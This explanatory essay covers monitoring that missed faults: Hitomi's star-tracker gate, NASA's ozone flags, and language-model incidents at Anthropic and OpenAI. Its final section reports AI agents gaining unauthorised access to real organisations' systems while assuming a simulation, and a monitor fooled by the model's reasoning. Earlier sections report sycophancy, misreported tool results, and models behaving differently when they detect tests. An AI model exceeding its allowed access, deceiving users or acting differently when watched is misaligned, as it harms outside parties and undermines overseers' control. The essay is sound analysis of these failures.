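The rejected readings contained strong evidence of what was wrong. A gap of one degree (3,600 arcseconds) is about 400 times the star tracker's stated accuracy of 8.8 arcseconds, too large for ordinary noise to explain. The gap then grew at 21.7 degrees per hour, which matched the bias estimate. A false bias estimate would produce that rate, while a broken star tracker could match it only by coincidence. Comparing the two rates would have shown that the bias estimate was probably wrong, but neither the software nor the ground staff compared them.

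### Software design

JAXA used the gate because the star tracker was sporadically noisy, the gyroscopes were fairly accurate by themselves, and the designers expected ground staff to handle any lasting disagreement. The fault was that the gate had no time limit, so the software treated six hours of disagreement the same way as one noisy reading.

The software's fault check also relied on the wrong estimate of the satellite's orientation. The check was supposed to trigger a safe mode if Hitomi turned too far from the Sun, but it calculated the Sun's direction from that estimate, according to which Hitomi was still pointing correctly.

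Hitomi carried a Sun sensor that could have shown that the estimate was wrong. The designers left it out of this check because it was accurate only within 20 degrees of the Sun, while the satellite could point up to 30 degrees away in normal use. They feared that unnecessary switches to safe mode would interrupt observations. They also rejected a switch to safe mode at 41 degrees. At the last contact Hitomi was pointing about 123 degrees from the Sun. Since it was turning at 21.7 degrees per hour, it must have passed 41 degrees soon after 06:00, about four hours before the thrusters fired.

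The designers gave up a lot of safety for a little observing time. If each unnecessary switch to safe mode had taken up a full day of the planned three years, eleven of them would have taken up 1% of the mission. The check would therefore have been worthwhile if it had reduced the risk of losing the satellite early by more than about 1 percentage point.

A second star tracker might also have helped, but JAXA had not finished adjusting the star trackers and was using only one that day. Even if both had been in use, the software would have ignored them whenever either was unavailable. JAXA designed the software this way to avoid small changes in orientation during observations.

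Reviewers had discussed some of these weaknesses before the launch. A committee confirmed that the bias estimate rose after a restart, and later discussions concluded that the filter needed no adjustment, although not every member agreed. The designers also considered an automatic alarm for a star tracker that had stopped updating the estimate, but left this monitoring to the ground staff.

### Operations

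Hitomi sent the ground a count of how many times in a row the star tracker had failed to update the estimate. JAXA had intended staff to act on this count but had not properly told them what to do, so nobody responded.

The satellite also made its turn at the end of a contact, so staff could not watch it finish. JAXA monitored the satellite through stations in Spain and Australia until mid-March, but from 17 March it used them only to measure the satellite's distance, without watching the other data. The data received at 05:49 already showed low power and unusual temperatures, both consistent with solar panels facing the wrong way.

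The star tracker had already behaved abnormally 19 times since launch. JAXA found that four of those events probably had the same cause as the dropout on 26 March, a shortage of bright stars under the tracker's default settings. Staff had planned to adjust the settings after that date. They had not given a substantive report of the events to the people responsible for safety, and they kept turning the satellite while it was out of contact.

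Early reports suggested there was little time to intervene. Scientific American's April 2016 article put the thruster firing at about 04:10, but JAXA's final report puts it about six hours later, after three contacts with ground stations.

### The thruster error

The false rotation of 21.7 degrees per hour would not have broken the satellite by itself. At that rate, Hitomi would have needed more than 16 hours to turn once. JAXA calculated that its solar panels would break off at about 150 degrees per second, roughly 25,000 times as fast.

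The rotation did lead Hitomi to use its thrusters. The satellite normally slowed its reaction wheels with magnetic devices that push against the Earth's magnetic field, but these work only when the software has the right orientation. Because the orientation was wrong, they failed to slow the wheels, which kept storing momentum. At the last contact the wheels held 112 of the 120 units they could store. After they reached the limit, the software switched to a safe mode that uses thrusters.

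This safe mode used the Sun sensor and a backup set of gyroscopes, so it did not depend on the false estimate. It should have pointed the panels at the Sun and waited for commands. But the thruster settings were wrong, so the thrusters made the satellite spin faster until parts broke off.

The wrong settings dated from 28 February, when JAXA extended a long arm carrying some of the instruments. This changed the satellite's mass distribution, so the thrusters needed new settings. An operator at a support company calculated them with two tools that had no manual. The operator had never done this task and did not know that negative numbers from the first tool had to be entered into the second as positive. A spoken request to test the result in a simulator did not make clear that the new settings needed checking, so nobody tested them. JAXA sent them to the satellite without noticing that they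 had not been tested.

Monitoring the filter's errors could not have revealed the faulty thruster settings, because those settings had no effect on the orientation estimate, but a simulation before the upload could have. If either the estimate or the thruster settings had been right, Hitomi would probably have survived 26 March.

### The 180-unit limit in NASA's ozone data

The ozone layer absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet light. Scientists measure its thickness in Dobson units, each equal to 0.01 mm of pure ozone at standard temperature and pressure. In May 1985, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin) reported a large fall in spring ozone over Antarctica. According to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, by 1984 the layer over the British station at Halley was about two-thirds as thick as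 in earlier decades.

NASA had been measuring ozone from its Nimbus-7 satellite since 1978, so people asked why it had not announced the discovery first. The usual answer was that NASA's software had thrown out the low values as errors, and that NASA found them only when it went back to its data after the British paper. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim kept hearing this story but could find nobody with any facts, so he wrote to NASA. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) includes the reply from Richard McPeters, head of NASA's ozone processing team.

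The satellite's ozone mapper made about 50 million measurements a year, a few of them faulty. McPeters wrote that the software flagged suspicious values but never simply discarded them. One rule flagged any value under 180 Dobson units, because no one had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. McPeters traced the myth that the software discarded data to a television interview with a colleague who had not been directly involved in processing the data.

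The limit came partly from the way the software calculated ozone. The satellite measured ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere, and the software converted this into an amount of ozone using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that these profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 units, so the software could not reliably process values far outside this range. A value under 180 could therefore mean a faulty measurement or an atmosphere outside the range the model was built for. Removing the flag would not have been enough, so the team had to extend the model, at first by extrapolating from the profiles for 200 and 250 units. Later maps made with better profiles had different values but the same basic patterns.

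### How the satellite team checked the low values

The team was nearly nine months behind in processing data because its computers were slow and there were no digital links. When it processed the data from October 1983, it noticed a sudden increase in flags. McPeters's letter dates this to July 1984, Bhartia and McPeters to June, and Gavin (2017), in *What did NASA know?*, to August.

The satellite was well past its one-year design life, so the team first suspected the instrument. It soon ruled this out and looked for ground measurements to compare. The only ones available came from the South Pole station, which reported a normal 300 units while the satellite showed less than 180. NASA had long relied on this station to check its satellites, but the station's readings were wrong because the operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths.

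The satellite and one ground station disagreed, so the team needed a third source. Halley had the right measurements but did not send them to the international archive. Japan's Syowa station had also measured low ozone in 1982, but its results did not appear until December 1984 and attracted little notice. In October 1984 the South Pole station sent new data directly to NASA, and these agreed with the satellite.

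| Date | NASA's satellite team | British scientists |
|---|---|---|
| October 1983 | Satellite records values under 180 units | Shanklin asks another NASA centre whether satellites confirm about 200 units at Halley |
| June–August 1984 | Notices the surge in flags; South Pole data contradict the satellite | |
| October 1984 | New South Pole data confirm the satellite | |
| December 1984 | Submits a conference abstract on the low values | |
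| May 1985 | | Publish their findings in *Nature* |
| August 1985 | Shows the first map of the ozone hole in Prague | |

Shanklin's letter went to NASA's Wallops centre, which was not responsible for the satellite instruments. Bhartia and McPeters found no record that anyone passed it on to the team responsible for them. The satellite data for that spring were still unprocessed, so the team could not have confirmed the readings at the time.

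The check that flagged the readings caused little of the delay. The backlog took up about eight of the 22 months between the measurements and the Prague conference, and resolving the conflict with data from the South Pole took about four more. The team then took two months to submit its abstract and waited another eight for the conference.

Most of this account comes from the people the myth blames, so it needs independent support. The abstract provides some by showing that the team knew of the low values months before the British paper appeared. The evidence for when the team noticed the flags is weaker. A reader's comment under Gavin's article quotes an interview in which Farman said that about 70% of the October data carried flags and that nobody had been told. But in the same interview he said that NASA knew about the low values by around January 1985, which also contradicts the popular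 story.

### The rejection rate as a warning

In both cases, the number of rejected or flagged readings was a better warning than any single reading. This number is available without waiting for true outcomes, and a well-tuned gate has a known normal rejection rate. If a gate should reject 0.3% of readings, a batch of 1,000 should contain about three rejections, and ten would be more than four standard deviations above that.

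The error-based drift detectors described earlier can monitor this rate if they treat each rejection as an error. If a CUSUM is set to detect a rise from 0.3% to 10%, each rejection adds about 0.95 to the sum and each accepted reading subtracts about 0.05. With an alarm threshold of 10, eleven rejections in a row trigger the alarm. The overconfident filter in the weather example, which rejected 13% of good readings, would trigger it after about 130 readings.

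Hitomi's star tracker produced four readings a second, so eleven rejections would have taken less than three seconds. Sensor noise often comes in bursts, so a practical rule would need a longer run of rejections. Even a rule that required ten minutes of uninterrupted rejections would have raised the alarm more than five hours before the thrusters fired.

The location of rejected readings can help show whether the readings or the model is at fault. According to Gavin, the satellite's ozone values were normal outside the Antarctic polar vortex, a ring of strong winds. This was evidence against a general fault in the instrument, but the readings near the pole could still have been wrong, because measurements are noisier when the Sun is low, as it is there.

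The flags also mattered because the share of flagged readings keeps rising as ozone falls, while the average of the unflagged readings can never fall below the 180-unit cutoff. Anyone who uses only the unflagged readings will therefore underestimate the loss. For example, if six readings over Antarctica are 140, 150, 160, 190, 200 and 210 units, their average is 175, but leaving out the three flagged readings raises it to 200.

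The flags could not detect the early decline, though. A fall from 300 to 200 units would have raised no flags, because every value would still have been above 180. Finding such a slow change requires comparing each spring with earlier ones, as Farman and colleagues did.

### Rejecting, flagging and independent measurements

NASA could keep suspicious ozone values and return to them months later. Hitomi's software had to decide how to steer many times a minute, so it could not flag a reading and wait for someone to check it. It did count the missed updates and send the count to the ground, so both systems produced a warning. NASA had people responsible for investigating a rise in flags, but nobody at JAXA had clear instructions for responding to the count.

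The two cases also differ in their use of independent measurements. Hitomi had a Sun sensor and a record of falling power, but its software used neither to check the estimate. NASA found an independent measurement, but it was wrong. Such a measurement, like the anchor observations that weather centres use, helps only if it is accurate.

In Norton's *Interview of Joseph Farman* (1999), Farman describes how the British team checked odd ozone readings against the temperature roughly 15 km up, because the two normally rose and fell together in spring. If only the ozone had changed, the team went back to the original notebooks to look for copying errors. The team also chose not to calibrate its instruments against the world standard, partly because shipping them so far could do more harm than good. This kept its measurements independent of the rest of the network, so an error in the standard could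 not have caused the trend at Halley.

A check like this can cast doubt on a real change, because it assumes that an old relation still holds. As ozone fell, the temperatures did not change to match. In another passage quoted under Gavin's article, Farman says that the steady winds and temperatures became an argument that air movement was not the cause. The mismatch would have made a single reading look like a mistake, but once it had lasted for years, it was evidence about the cause.

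### Design rules after Hitomi

JAXA drew three rules from the loss and applied them to its other satellites:

- Software should not go on rejecting the star tracker for long periods when it disagrees with the calculated orientation.
- When star tracker data are unusable, software should use real measurements, such as the Sun sensor's output or the power from the solar panels, to detect a wrong orientation and switch to safe mode.
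- Staff should send only settings that they verified before launch, or test new ones in a simulator first.

The first rule doesn't specify what should happen when the time limit runs out. If the software accepts the star tracker again, it may follow a broken instrument, and Hitomi's had been unreliable. Switching to a safe mode avoids having to decide which source is right, as long as the safe mode depends on neither. JAXA noted that a switch based on a Sun sensor with a wider field of view could have reset the bias estimate and let Hitomi recover using its reaction wheels instead of its thrusters.

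Carpenter and D'Souza recommend giving operators three settings for each type of measurement: apply the gate, reject every reading, or accept every reading. If a filter has started rejecting readings because it is overconfident, but its estimate still seems sound, they suggest resetting only its uncertainty, which widens the gate so that new readings can correct the estimate. After several hours, this might have been too late for Hitomi, because its estimate was far from the truth.

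For such cases, NASA advises keeping a backup orbit estimate, unaltered by measurements, from which the filter can restart. Carpenter and D'Souza add that spacecraft should regularly send statistics on rejected measurements to the ground, and that ground staff should be able to reproduce the filter's behaviour from the data they receive. Staff can then replay the rejected readings through a copy of the filter and see what it would have estimated if it had accepted them.

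## Language model services and the faults their tests missed

Hitomi's software could compare its calculated orientation with a star tracker's reading. A company that runs a language model, a program that writes text in reply to requests, usually has nothing similar to compare the answers with because most requests have no single correct answer. Two good summaries of the same report may have almost no sentences in common, and a bad summary may please the person who asked for it. The company therefore has to track other figures that tend to change when the answers get worse.

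### Substitutes for prediction error

| Substitute | What the company compares it with | When it is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a fixed set of test questions | The previous version's score | Before release | Covers only the situations someone chose to test |
| User ratings | Ratings of the previous version | Within days of a small trial | People may prefer a worse answer |
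| Complaints | The usual number of complaints | After release | Hard to tell from normal variation |
| Forecast rate of a particular fault | The rate observed after release | Weeks after release | Covers only faults that someone has defined |

Test scores are the measure most like an ordinary error rate, because the questions have known answers or the model's code must pass known checks. Companies usually collect ratings in an A/B test, which gives a randomly chosen group of users the new version while the rest keep the old one. A forecast fault rate gives a real prediction error, because the company predicts how often the model will do something unwanted and later counts how often it did.

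### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made answers from Claude, the company's language model, worse in August and September 2025. All three were in the systems that run the model:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of that model's requests.
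- A wrong setting on some servers, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context. A reply to an English question could contain Thai characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.
- A change to the way Claude selects words, also made in late August, triggered a hidden bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips.

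Claude calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, then draws one at random from the most likely candidates. In December 2024 Anthropic found that the most likely candidate sometimes disappeared, because parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and gave different results for which candidate was most likely. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they fixed the precision problem. The workaround had also been hiding the compiler bug, a separate fault that sometimes made the fast method for finding the most likely candidates return completely wrong results. A satellite's bias correction can hide a fault in a weather model in much the same way.

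The routing error became much worse on 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributes requests among its servers sent more of them to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong word in the middle of an answer may not change the final result. Anthropic also says it relied too much on noisy tests.

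The small share of affected requests would have made the routing error hard to detect even with good tests. Suppose Claude normally gets 80% of test questions right and the wrong servers lower this to 60%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the average falls by 0.16 points, and detecting that drop at three standard deviations takes about 560,000 questions. With 16% affected, the average falls by 3.2 points, and about 1,400 questions are enough. Both figures assume that the test questions pass through the same routing as users' requests. If they go straight to a correctly configured server, the test can't detect the fault, however many questions it includes.

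Users were in a better position to notice because the routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. Suppose 1,000 users send 100 requests each and 800 requests go to the wrong servers. If those 800 were spread evenly, most users would see at most one bad answer. If they all came from eight users, those eight would get only bad answers, while the other 992 would see no problem and might doubt the complaints.

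At first, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation. Suppose a service receives 200 complaints a day and a fault adds 10. Even if complaints arrive independently, the daily number varies by about 14, so the extra 10 would not stand out. Over three weeks, the extra complaints add up to 210, more than three times the chance variation of about 65 in the total. A CUSUM of complaints could therefore detect the fault within a few weeks. Real complaints come in bursts, for example after a popular post, so the CUSUM's threshold would have to be higher.

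When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's change to the servers. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and finished installing the fix on all platforms two weeks later. It reversed the changes behind the other two faults between 2 and 12 September. It also promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

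### The OpenAI update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, supported their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The fault was in the model itself, unlike Anthropic's faults, and the measures used in place of prediction error had looked good before release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. The model writes replies, several scoring systems rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy.

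The tests on fixed questions generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before release, reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the test results and released the update.

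The good A/B result was weak evidence that the answers had improved. A model trained partly to earn users' approval should do well when users rate it, whether it has become more helpful or only more agreeable. The test used much the same measure as the training, so it was likely to miss the differences between approval and good advice.

OpenAI now says the decision was wrong, but testers' impressions are not always reliable. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about nine in ten of the faulty updates and three in ten of the good ones. In 100 updates, they would be uneasy about 9 faulty ones and 27 good ones. Blocking all of these would hold back three good updates for each faulty one. A short delay to test whatever the testers noticed would be much less disruptive. In this case, a set of questions in which the user is plainly wrong could have shown whether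 the new model agreed with the user more often than the old one did.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even when the A/B results were good. It also planned an optional trial phase in which users could give feedback before release. These rules give more weight to human judgement, so their value depends on whether managers will delay a popular update because a few testers are uneasy.

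### Tracing a fault by counting a word

A later fault in OpenAI's training was much easier to trace because it involved a particular word. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

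That difference pointed to the training of the Nerdy personality, where one of the scores had favoured metaphors about such creatures. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other personalities. Breaking the count down by personality showed where to look for the cause of the change, which the overall count did not.

OpenAI removed the score and filtered the training data, but says its next model, GPT-5.5, had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed the model's frequent mentions of goblins as soon as they began testing it, and the company added an instruction to suppress them. The harmless word was easy to notice and count, but sycophancy is harder to measure because someone has to judge whether the user deserved the praise.

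### Claude Code in spring 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic reported three more faults, this time in Claude Code and related products. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives more detail than the earlier accounts on why testing failed.

| Change | In effect | Why testing did not prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude reasons for less time by default | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed slightly worse results, and Anthropic accepted this in return for faster answers |
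| A bug keeps deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and other changes hid it |
| An instruction tells Claude to write less | 16 to 20 April | The tests Anthropic ran before release showed no decline |

The tests did detect a decline from the shorter reasoning time, but Anthropic misjudged how much it would matter to users. Users could switch back to longer reasoning, and Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most kept the default. After more complaints, the company reversed the change.

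The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and trials by Anthropic's staff. The software was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but it did so again at every later step. Claude then carried on without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive. Staff had trouble reproducing the problem because of an internal experiment and a separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning. The display change hid the bug in most command-line sessions.

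Claude Code keeps recent text in a cache, which makes repeated requests cheaper. Anthropic believes that the bug's constant deletions also stopped this cache from working properly, which would explain separate complaints from users that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. A rise in requests that missed the cache could have been a warning that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the answers, though it would not have proved that the answers were worse.

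Anthropic found the harm from the writing instruction only during its investigation, when it removed lines from the standing instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop. If the score is normally around 80%, telling a 3-point drop from chance takes about 3,200 questions for each version. A broad set of tests will also produce some drops by chance. But this drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so it was less likely to be chance. Removing one instruction also had little downside, so Anthropic did not need strong evidence before acting.

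In 2025 Anthropic had promised continuous tests of its servers, but the 2026 faults were in products built on top of them. The company confirmed that the service it sells directly to developers was unaffected. It has since said that more staff will use the public version of Claude Code, that it will run a broad set of tests for every change to the standing instructions, and that it will gradually introduce any change that might reduce quality.

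Anthropic ultimately found these faults through specific, reproducible examples from users. A provider may also list such problems on its public status page, as it would an outage. OpenAI did this with *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), opened on 27 October. In the first notice, OpenAI gave no cause and did not specify whether answers were worse or only slower.

### Forecasting faults before release

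In the incidents described so far, nobody had predicted how often the fault would occur, so nobody could calculate an error. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, made such predictions for OpenAI's models in four steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing information that identifies the users.
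2. Delete the model's last reply in each one and have the new model write a replacement.
3. Have another language model, the grader, check each replacement for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. The share of replies with each behaviour is the forecast.
4. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers tested this on GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, using conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2. They improved the simulation after the release but finalised their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The table gives six of the 20 behaviours, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last two columns give the factor by which each method's forecast was off from the observed rate.

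| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Miss of the forecast | Miss if one assumes no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing off a calculation as a web search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
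| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| Misreporting the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |

The forecasts were often close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median miss of 1.5× over several releases, but the largest misses were about ten times as big. The worst miss was for the false web search. In a service with 10 million replies a day, the forecast would be 170 cases a day and the real number would be 3,520.

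The simulation predicted 11 of the 20 behaviours more accurately than the assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2, but its average score was no better. Assuming no change is hard to beat when little changes, as Google found when old official figures predicted flu better than its search data.

Williams and colleagues argue that the behaviours that change most are the ones that matter. The simulation did better on those, coming closer than the no-change rule for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least 1.5×. But a developer can identify those 11 only after release, and until then has only the simulation's predictions to go on. The simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5× for eight behaviours, of which five moved in the predicted direction and three moved the opposite way. The false web searches were among those three. The simulation predicted a large fall in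 their rate, but it rose by a large amount.

To find the source of the misses, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. The model and the mix of conversations were the same, so any remaining gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest misses came from the simulation. If it had been perfect, the worst miss would have been about 2.5×. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves users, and say they have since corrected it.

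Models that use tools are harder to simulate because their replies depend on web pages and files that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the forecast is meant to prevent. The researchers therefore had another language model imitate the tools. When this model had access to the original files and past results, a second model shown one real and one simulated session picked the real one about half the time, no better than guessing.

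Setting the forecasts and scoring rules in advance made mistakes easier to find. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers discovered that they had recorded one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 instead of 267.7. The error had made the no-change rule look worse than it was, and they published the results with and without the error.

### What the forecasts cannot detect

A grader that fails to recognise some kind of deception will miss it before and after release, so the forecast would match the observed rate but both would be too low. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but they warn that some kinds of deception are visible only in the model's written reasoning. If future models write down less of their reasoning, the measured rates could fall without any change in behaviour.

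Samples of conversations are also too small to catch the rarest faults reliably. OpenAI calculates that a fault occurring in about 0.003% of conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce it about ten times a day. Developers therefore also test with prompts chosen to provoke particular faults, although these tests are a poor guide to how common a fault will be. When the rate of disallowed content changed by at least 1.5×, the tests predicted the direction of the change correctly in 7 of 13 cases, compared with 12 of 13 for the simulation.

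Models can often distinguish such tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify sessions, it labelled 99% to 100% of conventional test sessions as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the test will make it look better than it is in real use. The simulation avoids much of this problem.

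### An assumption kept against the evidence

Language models also work as agents, which take many steps on their own to complete a task. If an agent's instructions contain a false assumption, each observation that conflicts with it is a kind of prediction error for the agent. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models disregarded such evidence. In cybersecurity tests, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. They gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

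In its first report, in July, Anthropic described the incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the systems were simulated. After further tests, it concluded that it should not have inferred what the models believed from what they wrote.

One test used Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. Anthropic took every result the model had received from the systems around it and showed each one separately to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the original model had clearly said so about only 1% during the incident. The comparison is not quite fair, because the copies had to answer a direct question and the original model could leave the matter unmentioned. But it did so for only 27% of the results, and it described 72% as part of the simulation.

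A second model spent some time checking whether its surroundings were real. It described 31% of the results from that period as signs of a real system, while a fresh copy described 66% that way. Both models could therefore recognise much of the evidence, but they interpreted it differently during the task.

An assumption can survive any amount of evidence if an agent judges each observation separately. Suppose an agent starts with a 1% belief that the systems are real, and each observation is twice as likely if they are. After ten independent observations, the odds have grown by a factor of 1,024, and the belief should be about 91%. If the agent instead starts again from 1% for each observation, it reaches about 2% every time and dismisses all ten. Hitomi's gate had a similar effect when it rejected each star tracker reading separately, however long the disagreement lasted.

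The assumption also grew stronger as Mythos 5 continued. Anthropic paused the session record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model settled on a harmful plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. This share later fell almost to zero, then rose to about 40% after the software replaced the long record with a summary. This suggests that the model's earlier reasoning helped keep the assumption in place.

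When Anthropic added clues that the systems were real, the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that they might be rose from about 11% to 88%, but it carried on about as often as before. It stopped pursuing its original plan only when told unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

Anthropic considers two explanations. Much of the models' training takes place in simulations, so they have usually been right to assume they are in one. The models may also interpret evidence in whatever way lets them continue the task. In an experiment that supports this explanation, Anthropic gave the second model an option to end an impossible task without penalty, and the model took it in every run within four steps of discovering that its original target was gone. Both explanations can be true, and Anthropic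 did not find a single root cause.

The mistaken assumption also misled an automated monitor that Anthropic ran on the record of the Mythos 5 incident to look for reckless actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat the situation as unreal. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Hitomi's fault check had a similar weakness because it relied on the same wrong orientation as the rest of the software. Removing the reasoning does not always help. In the second model's incident, the monitor raised flags because the model had described the harm in its reasoning, and it flagged nothing when the reasoning was removed.

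Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misconduct this serious. None of them combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the situation was simulated or real. Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle and one without. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on tests of conduct, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version more useful. Anthropic released it and now calls removing the exercises a mistake. As with OpenAI's flattering update, people's preference for one version outweighed weak evidence of a problem.

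Anthropic has since built a simulated copy of the situation. Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Before doing so, the newer models always wrote that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test. The result therefore does not show how often they would stop if the systems were real.
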